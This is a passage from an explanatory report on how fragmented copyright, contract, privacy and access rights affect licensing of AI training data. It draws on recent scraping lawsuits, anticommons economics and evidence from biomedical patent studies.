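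So far, Reddit has won only the choice of court. Parts of the order read like findings that Anthropic broke the contract, but they rest on allegations that Anthropic has yet to answer on the merits (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain". If the state court agrees with Reddit, though, Anthropic won't be able to rely on fair use as it did in *Bartz*.

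A platform that proves a breach of contract must still show what it lost. In a case about two nonprofits that scraped tweets to study hate speech, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. A platform may prefer an order to stop the scraping. In September 2026 LinkedIn secured one by agreement against two scraping companies, which must also destroy the data they took (Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations*). Neither case concerned training, but the remedies would matter to a developer whose model depends on scraped posts.

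Platforms can also invoke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Whether it applies depends on the kind of barrier. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a report that 30% of scrapes violate its instructions. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York held that a crawler that ignores robots.txt does not breach the DMCA's rules on circumvention. Barry Sookman's blog (2025) describes this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

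Systems that check whether a visitor is human get stronger protection. Google's SearchGuard, for example, admits people to its search results and tries to keep out bots. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a tool for extracting those results, and Perplexity, an AI answer service that allegedly used the tool to collect snippets of Reddit posts. Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other scrapers had accessed almost three billion result pages in two weeks. On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut to other visitors. Whitford (2026), in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, says his reading of the DMCA could help plaintiffs in disputes over training.

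He also held that the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue, so Reddit could sue over posts it doesn't own. But he dismissed its unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because he thought they amounted to complaints about copying. Thompson had allowed both kinds of claim against Anthropic, but the facts differed, since SerpApi had taken the posts from Google's pages rather than Reddit's site.

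A platform's power over access still depends partly on its users. Another judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi in July 2026 because Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose work appeared in its results (Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*). Reddit did better because it could cite the rights that users grant it and the restrictions in its agreement with Google.

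### Library subscriptions

University subscriptions to journals and e-books come with contractual limits on use. In *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, a paper for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026) observe that an e-book licence may prohibit computer analysis that fair use would allow with the printed edition. They describe an MIT project that extracted recipes for making metal oxides from about 12,000 research papers. The recipes are facts, which copyright doesn't protect, but a publisher's contract can still forbid researchers from collecting them by machine.

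Unlike Singapore, the United States has no clear statute that stops contracts from taking away copyright exceptions. Hansen, Xu and Samberg (2025) report in *Contractual Override* that publishers have sent libraries demand letters over researchers' alleged breaches, and that a publisher can cut off a whole campus because of one user. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Unfair licensing practices*, librarians say that publishers have pushed since 2023 to prohibit the use of e-books and journals with AI systems. Some vendors sell permission for AI use separately, and the University of California (2024) says they may charge tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars for it.

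Authors Alliance (2024) notes that more than forty countries, including those of the EU, reserve text mining rights for scientific research by research institutions. EU law also stops contracts from overriding those rights. Without that protection, American researchers face a problem closer to an anticommons than the one Ross faced with Westlaw. A project that uses journals from thirty publishers may have to comply with thirty sets of terms, and no publisher can waive another's.

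### A Reddit thread and a pop song

Two invented examples show how the claims accumulate. In the first, forty people discuss their landlords on Reddit. One of them pastes in several paragraphs from a newspaper, and others name two landlords and a tenant who is ill.

The forty commenters own the copyright in whatever they wrote that is original enough to protect, but they let Reddit sublicense their posts, so a contract with Reddit can cover both the copyright and access to the site. Reddit can't license the newspaper's paragraphs, because the person who pasted them didn't own them. Under the GDPR, the developer doesn't need consent if it can rely on legitimate interests, but the forty users and the three people they named can all object. Information about the tenant's illness falls under the GDPR's stricter rules for health data. Publicity law hardly matters here, because the developer isn't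 using a landlord's name to sell anything.

The second example is a pop song by three writers, each signed to a different music publisher. A singer performed it, a record company owns the recording (the "master"), and a streaming service carries it. The words and music are one copyright work and the recording is another. In the United States, any co-owner of the words and music can usually grant a non-exclusive licence for the whole. Music publishers customarily license only their own shares, however, so a careful developer would approach all three. A licence from ASCAP, an American collecting society for songwriters, wouldn't help because it covers public performance, not copying.

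The developer would also need the singer's agreement to sell imitations of the singer's voice. Even after settling with the publishers and the record company, it could face a claim over how it got the file. In 2025 record companies accused Suno of circumventing YouTube's technical protections to copy songs, and they treated this as a separate wrong from training on the songs.

| Type of claim | Reddit thread | Pop song |
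|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 41 possible owners, covered by contracts with Reddit and the newspaper | Three music publishers and the record company |
| Publicity | Normally nobody | The singer, if the product imitates the voice |
| Personal data, in the EU | 43 people may object | The singer and three writers may object |
| Contract and access | Reddit, under the same contract | The streaming service, unless the record company supplies the file |
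| Permissions needed in advance | 2 | 4 to 6 |

The thread has far more rights holders than the song but needs fewer permissions, because Reddit's users had already agreed to let it sublicense their comments. Without that agreement, a developer that wanted every permission would have to approach the forty commenters, the newspaper and Reddit, a total of 42 parties for a single page. If copyright law allows the training, the developer doesn't need permission from the newspaper or the commenters, but it still needs Reddit's if Reddit's contract claim holds up.

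### Licences that don't match the data

Developers often start from datasets that others have assembled, and the licences on these can be missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them for post-training. *A Large-Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) reported that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets and that more than half of the licences they did list contained errors. The listed licence was often more permissive than the creator had intended. By checking the original sources, the auditors cut the share with no known licence to about 30%.

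Even an accurate licence label may omit restrictions on the underlying material. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), a later audit by the Initiative, found restrictive licences on fewer than a third of nearly 4,000 datasets. Yet more than 80% of the source content in the widely used ones carried restrictions on commercial use. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), from a team at LG AI Research, reached a similar result by using an AI agent to trace each dataset back through its sources. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences appeared to allow commercial use, only 605, or 21%, still qualified once the team took the sources' terms into account.

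These figures count written restrictions, and a court might not enforce all of them. Some are website terms like those Alsup refused to uphold, and others would not matter if training is fair use. The figures do show that a developer can't rely on a dataset's label to know whose permission it has.

Nobody can license a right that belongs to someone else. The Flickr photographers could license their copyright to IBM but could not consent for their subjects. Archives raise the same problem. Schneider and colleagues note that old papers may contain private information even where no copyright obstacle remains.

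A court ruling on one claim can leave others open. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't breach the federal law against hacking, but in 2022 a trial judge held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms of service. A developer can ask a dataset's seller to guarantee that every right is clear and to pay for any claims. But the guarantee covers only what the seller can afford to pay, and it doesn't stop people the seller forgot to ask from suing the developer.

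## How would many separate rights block training or make it too dear?

Even if thousands of owners have an enforceable right to refuse, they won't necessarily hold a developer back. Economic theory suggests three ways they might. Overpricing occurs when owners set their fees separately and the total is higher than would be best even for the owners. Holdout occurs when an owner refuses or delays permission in order to get a larger share of the gain. Transaction costs can prevent a licence that both sides want. Arguments about AI often treat the three as one problem, but overpricing and holdout need an owner whose work the developer can't easily do without, while transaction costs are the same however replaceable the work is.

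### Why separate fees add up to too much

In 1838, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot used brass, an alloy of copper and zinc, to show how separate monopolies lead to overpricing. If one monopolist sells the copper and another sells the zinc, brass costs more than it would if a single firm sold both, and the two monopolists together earn less than that firm would. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) applies this argument to patents.

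Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, used similar reasoning to build the formal model of the anticommons that Heller had said was missing. In their example, one person sells green permits for a car park beside a village, another sells red ones, and every driver needs one of each.

The same algebra can describe training. Suppose that many developers are each considering one project, and that the projects' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $1 million. Every project needs permission from the same n owners. Each owner sets a fee, p, and the fees add up to a total price, P. A developer goes ahead only if its project is worth at least P, so the share of projects that go ahead is:

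Q = 1 − P

An owner's income is its own fee multiplied by the share of projects that go ahead, or p × Q. If it raises the fee slightly, it collects a little more from every project that continues, which is a gain in proportion to Q. It also loses the whole fee, p, on each project that drops out. The owner does best when the two effects balance, at p = Q. Every owner reasons in the same way, so all the fees are equal and P = n × p. Putting that into the first equation gives p = 1 − np, and therefore:

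p = 1/(n + 1)

P = n/(n + 1)

Q = 1/(n + 1)

| Owners | Fee each | Total price | Share of projects that go ahead | Owners' joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Each of the nine owners charges only a fifth of what a single owner would, but their combined fees stop four-fifths of the projects that a single owner would have allowed. Together the nine earn 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a single owner. Developers lose proportionally more, since their combined gain after fees drops from 0.125 to 0.005.

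Two owners could avoid this by charging 0.25 each, which adds up to the single owner's price and earns each of them 0.125. But either one can earn more for a while by raising its fee to 0.375. Its income then rises to 0.141, while the other's falls to 0.094 because fewer projects go ahead and pay the fees. The other owner now has a reason to raise its fee too, and both end up charging 0.33 and earning 0.111.

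When the fees are royalties on one product, lawyers call the result royalty stacking. Economists still disagree about how much of it occurs in industries such as smartphones. Shapiro's more general version allows for owners' costs and any pattern of demand. With N owners, the combined percentage markup over cost is N times a single monopolist's if buyers are equally sensitive to price in both cases. The total price in the table rises less steeply than this because buyers become more sensitive to price as it climbs.

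Buchanan and Yoon also found that nine people who each hold a veto over the car park (an anticommons) destroy as much of its value as nine people who may all use it and can't keep one another out (a commons). The two losses are exactly equal only when the demand curve is a straight line, as it is here.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every permission is essential, and that each owner quotes every project the same fee without knowing what any particular project is worth. It also assumes that owners can't agree on a joint price, although all of them would gain from one. The usual way to set a joint price is a patent pool, in which owners license their patents as a package. The model counts projects rather than sales, which suits AI training. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that large licences usually charge a fixed sum for access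 to a whole collection. A fixed fee doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer, but it can prevent a project from starting.

### Waiting to be the last to sign

An owner who knows what the buyer's project is worth can try holding out instead. Suppose a developer wants to build a transcription tool for a rare dialect and needs three sets of recordings, each owned by a different person. The finished tool would be worth $900,000. Preparing the recordings costs $150,000, which the developer has to spend before negotiating. It then deals with the owners one at a time, paying each on signing, and each time splits the gain still at stake evenly with that owner.

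By the time the developer reaches the third owner, it has already paid for preparation and paid the other two owners. The $900,000 depends on one signature, so the third owner gets $450,000. The developer can foresee this when it bargains with the second owner, so the two have only $450,000 to split, and the second owner gets $225,000. Likewise, the first owner gets $112,500. That leaves the developer $112,500, which doesn't cover its preparation costs. It loses $37,500 on a project that could have made $750,000 for the developer and the three owners together, so a developer that foresees this won't start.

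Each owner wants to sign last, so the owners may also stall until the developer gives up. A contract that pays nobody unless everybody signs would remove the advantage of waiting. The developer and each owner would then get a quarter, or $225,000, and the project would go ahead. With nine owners, though, the developer would get a tenth, or $90,000, which is again less than it spent on preparation.

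Buchanan and Yoon point out that an owner who is a "genuine zealot" may be indifferent to any offer, so the usual commercial pressure towards a deal doesn't work. A novelist who objects to AI on principle may be such an owner, and a developer that can't do without that novelist's books would then be unable to license them.

### What people ask for in experiments

In *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together* (2006), Depoorter and Vanneste tested the theory on about three hundred students. In one exercise, each student owned one of five parts of a resource, each with a market value of $50. When the buyer needed any two of the parts, students asked for an average of about $65. When the buyer needed all five, they asked for about $100 each, so the buyer would have had to pay about $500 for parts worth $250.

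In another exercise, students learned how much the buyer stood to gain. Each asked for roughly a quarter of the gain, whether it was $300 or $10,000. Five such demands add up to more than the whole gain, though each may seem reasonable to the person making it. The buyer with $10,000 to gain faced demands totalling $12,300.

Uncertainty made the demands less realistic. When the buyer had a one in ten chance of making the gain, each student still asked for about 14% of the full amount. Together they wanted about seven times what the project was worth on average. If owners of training data behave like this, speculative projects will suffer most, because owners will base their prices on the best outcome they can imagine for the developer.

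These were opening demands in hypothetical sales. Depoorter and Vanneste argue that opening prices tend to stick, but they leave negotiation among many owners to later research, and real sellers usually come down. In the exercise with two parts, students also overcharged even when they were easy to replace. Competition among five sellers for two sales should have pushed the price towards $50, so only the rise from $65 to $100 is good evidence of an anticommons effect.

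A later study from the same group, *From 'Tragedy' to 'Disaster'*, also challenges the algebra's symmetry between commons and anticommons. Parisi, Vanneste and colleagues found more opportunism in an anticommons than in an equivalent commons, and a greater risk of underuse.

### Can a developer do without one page?

All these results concern complements, which are inputs worth more when used together, as copper and zinc are for a brass maker. Shapiro notes that where inputs are substitutes, meaning a manufacturer can replace one with another, competition between their owners can solve much of the problem. A seller of red permits can charge a lot because a driver without one can't park. The owner of a web page can charge at most what the developer would lose by leaving that page out, which is normally very little.

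The economists in Lutes (2025), *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, whom the US Copyright Office brought together, note that training data has diminishing returns. After a certain point, each extra piece improves a model less than the one before. The table below uses invented numbers to show what this implies. A developer has a billion pages, and every doubling of the collection adds about $69 million to the model's value. (The value is $100 million multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of pages.)

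| Who refuses | Pages lost | Loss to the developer | Loss per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner of one page | 1 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| A publisher | 1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| Half of all owners, together | 500 million | $69 million | $0.14 |
| Nine-tenths of all owners, together | 900 million | $230 million | $0.26 |

The owner of a single page has no holdout power, because the developer would rather drop the page than pay a dollar for it. Overpricing also disappears, because an owner who raises the fee loses the sale without hurting other owners, unlike the two permit sellers, whose price increases hurt each other.

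Meta relied on similar reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta*. *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025), a blog post, quotes an account of the case in which Meta's expert witness said that one book changed a model's score on standard tests by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Meta concluded that there could be no market, since none of the authors' works had economic value "individually, as training data". The table shows the weakness of this argument. Each page is worth only ten cents, but the billion pages still have value, and a large group of owners acting together could demand far more than its members could separately. Pooling therefore lowers the price of complements but raises the price of substitutes, because the owners of substitutes stop competing with one another.

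Actual prices also don't fit well with Meta's position that a single book's effect is indistinguishable from noise. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a deal in which the publisher HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title. A buyer might pay that for clean files or legal safety, or because it was buying many titles at once, but the price is still strange if each book adds so little.

How replaceable a work is also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. In *Cloze Encounters*, Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj estimated that access to Books3, a collection of pirated books, raised the measured performance of some language models by 21 to 23%. They measured performance with a cloze test, in which the model fills in a gap in a passage. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag replies that the result is an artefact of this very narrow definition of performance. A model can hardly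 complete a passage from an obscure novel it has never seen, and no other novel can substitute for it, but almost any novel will do for learning English grammar.

Substitution between whole categories of text matters more to large owners. Lutes gives the example of a rule that required licences for newspaper archives but left discussion sites like Reddit free to use. Newspapers would have little bargaining power if a model trained on Reddit discussions of current events were nearly as good as one trained on their archives, but they could charge a great deal if it were much worse. The developer also loses nothing from a drop in quality that customers don't notice. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that free public datasets such as Common Crawl hold prices down because developers can use them as substitutes, but that researchers have yet to measure how far one kind of data can replace another.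 It is therefore well supported that single web pages are near-substitutes in general-purpose training, but uncertain whether entire categories are.

### The $50 licence

Transaction costs remain a problem even when every page is replaceable. Suppose arranging a licence costs $50, which pays for perhaps an hour of someone's time to find the owner, agree terms and record the permission. The page adds $0.10 to the model's value, as in the table, so the developer loses $49.90 even if the owner charges nothing. Switching to another page doesn't help, because arranging that licence would also cost $50.

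The publisher's million-page archive is worth $100,000 to the developer, so $50 for a licence hardly matters, and neither would $20,000 in legal fees. At $50 a licence, a developer would break even at 500 pages and ignore every owner with fewer. If each of the billion pages had a different owner, reaching all of them would cost $50 billion, or about 24 times what the whole collection is worth in the example. These obstacles would exist even if no owner were greedy or stubborn.

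Real deals fit the pattern these sums would predict. Lutes infers that developers have licensed mainly from organisations that control many works, and that the two sides probably bargained over the average value of a work in the portfolio. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only seven of the 24 major deals they examined paid the people who created the data. They explain that individual creators fall below the laboratories' minimum deal size. Independent music tracks do sell for €0.30 to €2 each, but only through intermediaries that bundle them.

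According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Meta tried to license books from publishers but dropped the idea because it would be "more difficult than anticipated". This suggests that transaction costs were an obstacle, as does the finding that individual authors usually held the rights. But Meta could get the same books free from pirate libraries, so its decision doesn't prove that licensing would have cost more than the books were worth.

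A missing licence doesn't always mean something has gone wrong. If an illustrator wouldn't accept less than $5 for a picture that adds $0.10 to a model's value, no deal would happen even if negotiation were free, and Lutes describes this as the efficient outcome. But if the illustrator would have accepted $0.02, paperwork prevents a deal that would have left both sides better off. Both pictures go unlicensed, so counting missing licences can't distinguish the two cases.

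The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would trade their way to an efficient result whoever held the rights at the start. When bargaining is expensive, who starts with the rights usually determines the result. Lutes explains this by comparing opt-in and opt-out systems. Owners who would earn next to nothing won't spend even five minutes opting in, and they won't spend five minutes opting out unless they feel strongly. The law's default rule therefore determines what happens to most small works, which is why the EU's opt-out and Britain's requirement of permission can have such different effects on the same blog post.

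Transaction costs can also fall. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving each creator a software agent that holds the creator's terms and negotiates with developers' agents in a fraction of a second. In its example, a novelist lets researchers mine her novel for free and charges commercial users ten cents. If such a system cut the cost of arranging a licence from $50 to one cent, the break-even point in the example above would fall from 500 pages to a single page.

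The article concedes that markets run by software agents could fail in new ways and would need supervision. It also notes that scholars once expected digital rights management, software that controls copying, to make licensing almost effortless, and later explored blockchains for the same purpose. An agent would save a developer the cost of negotiating with Alice, but it could protect her novel only if pirated copies weren't available elsewhere. *Position* suggests a less futuristic solution, collective licensing through bodies such as the Copyright Clearance Center, which spreads the cost of one negotiation over many works.

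### Where permissions really are complements

Several rights on the same work are complements, even if the work as a whole is replaceable. The invented pop song, for example, has three music publishers and a record company. If each of the four sets its own fee, the total is 0.80 (the four-owner row of the first table), instead of the 0.50 that a single owner would charge. The developer can't leave out the difficult part, because it can't take the melody out of a recording the way it could cut a newspaper's paragraphs out of a Reddit thread.

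A developer that only needs ten thousand assorted songs can replace this one with another, which limits what the four owners can demand. But each layer of rights still adds transaction costs. If each licence costs $50 to arrange, the four cost $200, for a track that might be worth €2.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* describes how Taylor Swift escaped a similar arrangement. Her first record company owned the original recordings of her first six albums, and in 2019 music manager Scooter Braun's company acquired them. Swift had kept her rights as a songwriter, so once her contract allowed it, she re-recorded old songs and released them as "Taylor's Version". She couldn't make Braun's company sell her the originals, but the new recordings were a substitute, so anyone who wanted one of the songs for a film could get a recording from her. Her success depended on an enormous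 and loyal audience, and record companies have since tightened the contract terms that restrict re-recording.

Specialised models can also depend on one archive. Lutes imagines a tool that suggests plots for a television show after training on the show's old scripts. The developer can't substitute other scripts but knows who owns the ones it needs, and Lutes expects the two sides to reach an efficient deal. If they don't, the obstacle is a monopoly rather than an anticommons.

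Overpricing occurs only when different owners hold indispensable archives. If a chemistry model needed the journals of three publishers, each covering different reactions, the formula gives a total price of 0.75 and lets a quarter of projects go ahead, compared with half under one owner. With thirty indispensable publishers, the share would be about 3%. These estimates are probably too pessimistic for most science, since papers from different publishers often report the same facts and a researcher could leave some of them out. They are more realistic in a small field where each publisher holds results that nobody else has published. There, one publisher that refuses on principle can stop the project, whereas the novelist who objects to AI only removes a few books from a general model's training data.

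A replaceable work can also become hard to remove once training is over. Shapiro describes a manufacturer that could easily have designed its product around a patent, but learns of the patent only after large-scale production has begun. The patent owner can then demand far more than the invention is worth, because redesigning the product would be expensive. Similarly, a developer can leave out a page before training for ten cents, but may have to retrain the model to remove it afterwards. If a court were willing to stop the model's use, the page's owner could use the cost of retraining as leverage. American judges may award money instead of ordering the use to stop, which weakens that threat, but the award can also bear little relation to what a work adds to a model. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* came to about $3,000 per book, which had more to do with the statutory damages Anthropic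 risked over its pirated copies than with what any one book added to Claude.

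## Did fragmented patents slow research and innovation?

The best-tested prediction of an anticommons concerns patents on medical research. In 1998, Heller and the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg argued in *Science* that too many patents on early discoveries could hold back new drugs and other medical products, because a company would need too many licences before selling them.

The warning followed a rush of patenting. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms, and Congress made it easier for universities to patent discoveries made with federal money. Universities and companies began to patent gene fragments and laboratory tools that scientists had once shared. The number of biotechnology patents issued each year rose from 2,000 in 1985 to more than 13,000 in 2000, according to *Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation* (Walsh, Arora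 and Cohen, 2003).

Heller and Eisenberg's reasons for expecting deals to fail could apply equally to training data. Arranging many licences might cost more than the project was worth. Patent owners ranged from universities to chemical companies, which had different aims and negotiated in different ways. Nobody knew what an early discovery would turn out to be worth, so buyers and sellers would disagree about its price. In radio, the Marconi Company, the inventor Lee de Forest and AT&T had similarly been deadlocked over their patents for about ten years, until the US Navy pushed for the creation of a new company, RCA, in 1919.

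### Few projects stopped

Walsh and colleagues interviewed 70 people, most of them lawyers, managers and scientists at ten drug companies, 15 biotechnology firms and six universities. Of the 55 who addressed the question, 54 couldn't name a project that had stopped because several patent owners failed to agree. One interviewee's firm had ended about a quarter of its projects in the previous year, but none because of trouble licensing research tools. The usual reasons were that the science looked unpromising or the market too small.

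The interviewees agreed that there were far more patents than before. But when lawyers examined the patents that seemed relevant to a project, they could usually set most of them aside. *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?* (Eisenberg 2008) reviews this study and several later ones. In one of these, based on interviews by Dianne Nicol and Jane Nielsen in Australia, lawyers described the same pattern.

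| Project | Patents found at first | Patents that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Research on adrenergic receptors, Heller and Eisenberg's own example | 135 | A small number at most |
| Maize engineered to make haemoglobin | 500 applications | 13 |
| Drug projects in the American interviews | Sometimes hundreds | Usually none, or 6 to 12 in a complicated case |
| A typical search, by one Australian estimate | 12 to 40 | One or two, or a few more |

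Companies coped because they needed so few licences. The Australian who gave the estimate thought that "anything beyond three is probably too many". German firms told another team of researchers that they could tolerate one to three licences per product, but that seven or more would endanger it.

Royalties on research tools were also bearable, usually totaling 1 to 5% of a drug's sales. The American interviewers heard of only one project that royalty stacking had ended, and in that case a careless manager had agreed to too many royalties.

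Golden Rice, which is engineered to contain beta-carotene, was an extreme case, involving as many as 70 pieces of intellectual property and 15 pieces of technical property spread over 31 institutions. After about a year of talks, Monsanto, Zeneca and others agreed to license their rights free of charge for use in poor countries. Walsh and colleagues admit that the case is unusual, because the rice had little commercial value and policymakers were pressing for a deal. The number of relevant patents also varied by country, with about 40 in the United States and none in Bangladesh or Thailand, much as a model's copyright position depends on where its developer trains it.

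Larger surveys had similar results. In a study published in 2005, John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen questioned 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and non-profits. Asked whether they had used anyone else's patented knowledge in the previous two years, only 32 of the 381 who answered thought they had. Four of the 32 had changed their approach, five had been delayed by more than a month, and none had abandoned the work. In surveys by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that Eisenberg describes, about 1% of more than 2,000 American scientists and only one respondent in Japan had dropped a project because of trouble acquiring protected technology.

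### Working solutions

Walsh, Arora and Cohen called the ways researchers got past patents "working solutions". Some firms took licences, and many infringed. Others invented around a patent, did the work in a country where it didn't apply, challenged it in court, or used public databases instead.

A third of the interviewees from industry, and all nine from university or government laboratories, admitted to sometimes using patented research tools without a licence. One said, "I think there is a lot of infringement out there." Because most experiments lead nowhere, firms saw little point in paying for every tool in advance, and thought they could take a licence later if a drug looked promising. They also knew that patent owners would struggle to find out which tools a laboratory was using. By the time a drug reached the market, the six-year limit on claims might have passed.

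Owners often chose not to enforce their patents. A university doing non-commercial research would owe little in damages, and a company that sued one would get bad publicity and might later need that university's help. By contrast, a hospital in Miami annoyed researchers by charging about $12 for each use of a genetic test. The manager of a diagnostics firm explained that the hospital was not in the industry, so it had no reason to keep on good terms with researchers.

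American universities had assumed that patent law exempted their research. In 2002, in *Madey v. Duke*, the federal appeal court for patent cases confirmed that the exemption is very narrow. In the survey of 414 researchers, only 2% had started checking for patents since the ruling. The ruling exposed almost every laboratory to lawsuits, but it made little practical difference because almost nobody sued.

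These answers show that researchers often didn't ask patent owners for permission, so they don't establish that the owners would all have agreed. If every laboratory had sought every licence, there would have been many more negotiations, and nobody knows how many would have failed.

### The costs that interviews can miss

Patents may deter a company from ever starting a project. A lawyer at a biotechnology firm told Walsh and colleagues that when the patents look "too formidable, the project never gets off the ground". The researchers doubted that this happened often. They argued that firms can't predict early on which tools they will need, so if patents were a serious obstacle, some projects would have run into them halfway. Nicol and Nielsen disagreed, concluding from similar interviews that an unknown number of projects had been dropped before anyone could count them. Eisenberg concludes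 that the risk is real for companies that develop products, though perhaps smaller than she and Heller had feared.

She also objects that most respondents in the largest surveys were academic scientists, whom patent owners tend to leave alone, while the prediction was mainly about companies with products to sell. Laboratories that sell genetic tests are easier to find and more worth suing. In a survey of 132 directors of American testing laboratories, a quarter had stopped offering a test because of a patent or licence, and 53% had decided not to develop a new one for the same reason. This is much stronger evidence of lost activity than the surveys of academics, but it may have little to do with fragmentation. Some laboratories gave up because a single company, such as Myriad Genetics with its breast cancer gene patents, wouldn't offer them a licence on acceptable terms.

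Even when research went ahead, checking patents took time and money. One lawyer described spending three or four weeks screening patents, then three to six months on the five to 20 that remained. The research usually continued in the meantime. A large drug company spent about $2 million a year evaluating other people's patents and negotiating over them. That was roughly a thousandth of its research budget, but the same sum could cripple a small firm. One start-up had to use public data because access to a commercial gene database would have cost several times its annual budget.

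Scientists had more trouble getting physical materials, such as cell lines and genetically altered mice, than they had with patents. In the survey of 414, 19% said that their most recent request for a material had failed. Each year, about one researcher in 14 abandoned a project because other academics didn't supply requested materials. Cohen and Walsh later concluded that academics exclude one another mainly through secrecy or by withholding materials, and rarely through patents.

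Eisenberg explains the difference by the "burden of inertia". A scientist who copies a patented technique can keep using it unless the owner finds out and decides to act, but a scientist who needs somebody else's mouse has to wait until the owner agrees to send it. High transaction costs therefore help the first scientist and hurt the second.

The same distinction applies to training data. A developer can copy an open web page and wait for a complaint, but must get the owner's permission before using an archive kept offline or behind an effective barrier. The number of rights holders is therefore little help in judging how much fragmentation hinders AI development unless we also know whether developers must ask first or owners must object.

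### What happens to research when a right appears or disappears

People's accounts of abandoned projects depend on their memory and honesty, so several economists have instead compared research on the same discovery with and without legal protection.

Scientists often publish a discovery and also patent it. The article appears within months but the patent takes years, so other researchers first read about the discovery before any patent covers it. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, used this delay to study how patents affect citations. Of the 340 articles they examined, published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999, 169 described discoveries that were patented, on average about three years after the article. After the patent was granted, citations to these articles fell by 9 to 17% relative to similar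 articles without patents. The decline grew with time and was clearest for authors from the public sector.

That is a modest effect on citations, which are only a rough guide to research. A scientist who keeps using a patented technique without permission may prefer not to mention it. Mowery, Thompson and Ziedonis examined patents that the University of California had licensed to companies and found that licensing generally did not reduce citations to the related papers, but may have done so where the patent covered something other scientists needed for their own research.

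In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), the economist Heidi Williams found a larger effect in data on the human genome. The company Celera published a draft of the genome in 2001, before the public Human Genome Project had finished. The project put its results in the public domain, but Celera protected its data with contracts. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Each gene became free to use once the public project sequenced it again, and by 2003 the project had done this for all 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first.

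By 2009, 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of other genes sequenced in the same year. Part of that gap arose because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, apparently without favouring the more promising ones. Research on the genes that became free in 2003 was still behind years later, as if the extra year under contract had permanently set it back by a year. She estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

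Celera was a single owner, so this was not an anticommons, but the case shows how ordinary transaction costs can block research even when the restriction lasts two years at most. A company that negotiated early had to reveal its idea to Celera, which might pursue the idea itself, while one that waited until it had a product had already spent its money and was in a weak position to bargain. Williams cautions that she didn't measure the benefits of Celera's involvement, which may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome.

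*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, 2015) uses court decisions to study how patents affect later innovation. The federal appeal court for patents assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges are more likely than others to invalidate a patent, so chance partly decides which patents survive. After the court invalidated a patent, later inventors cited it about 50% more often on average. The increase occurred in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. It came entirely from small firms building on patents held by large companies.

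Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to confirming the anticommons theory, because the effect was concentrated in fields with complex products and many separate patent owners. But patents that reach an appeal court are unusually valuable and contested, so most other patents probably block much less innovation.

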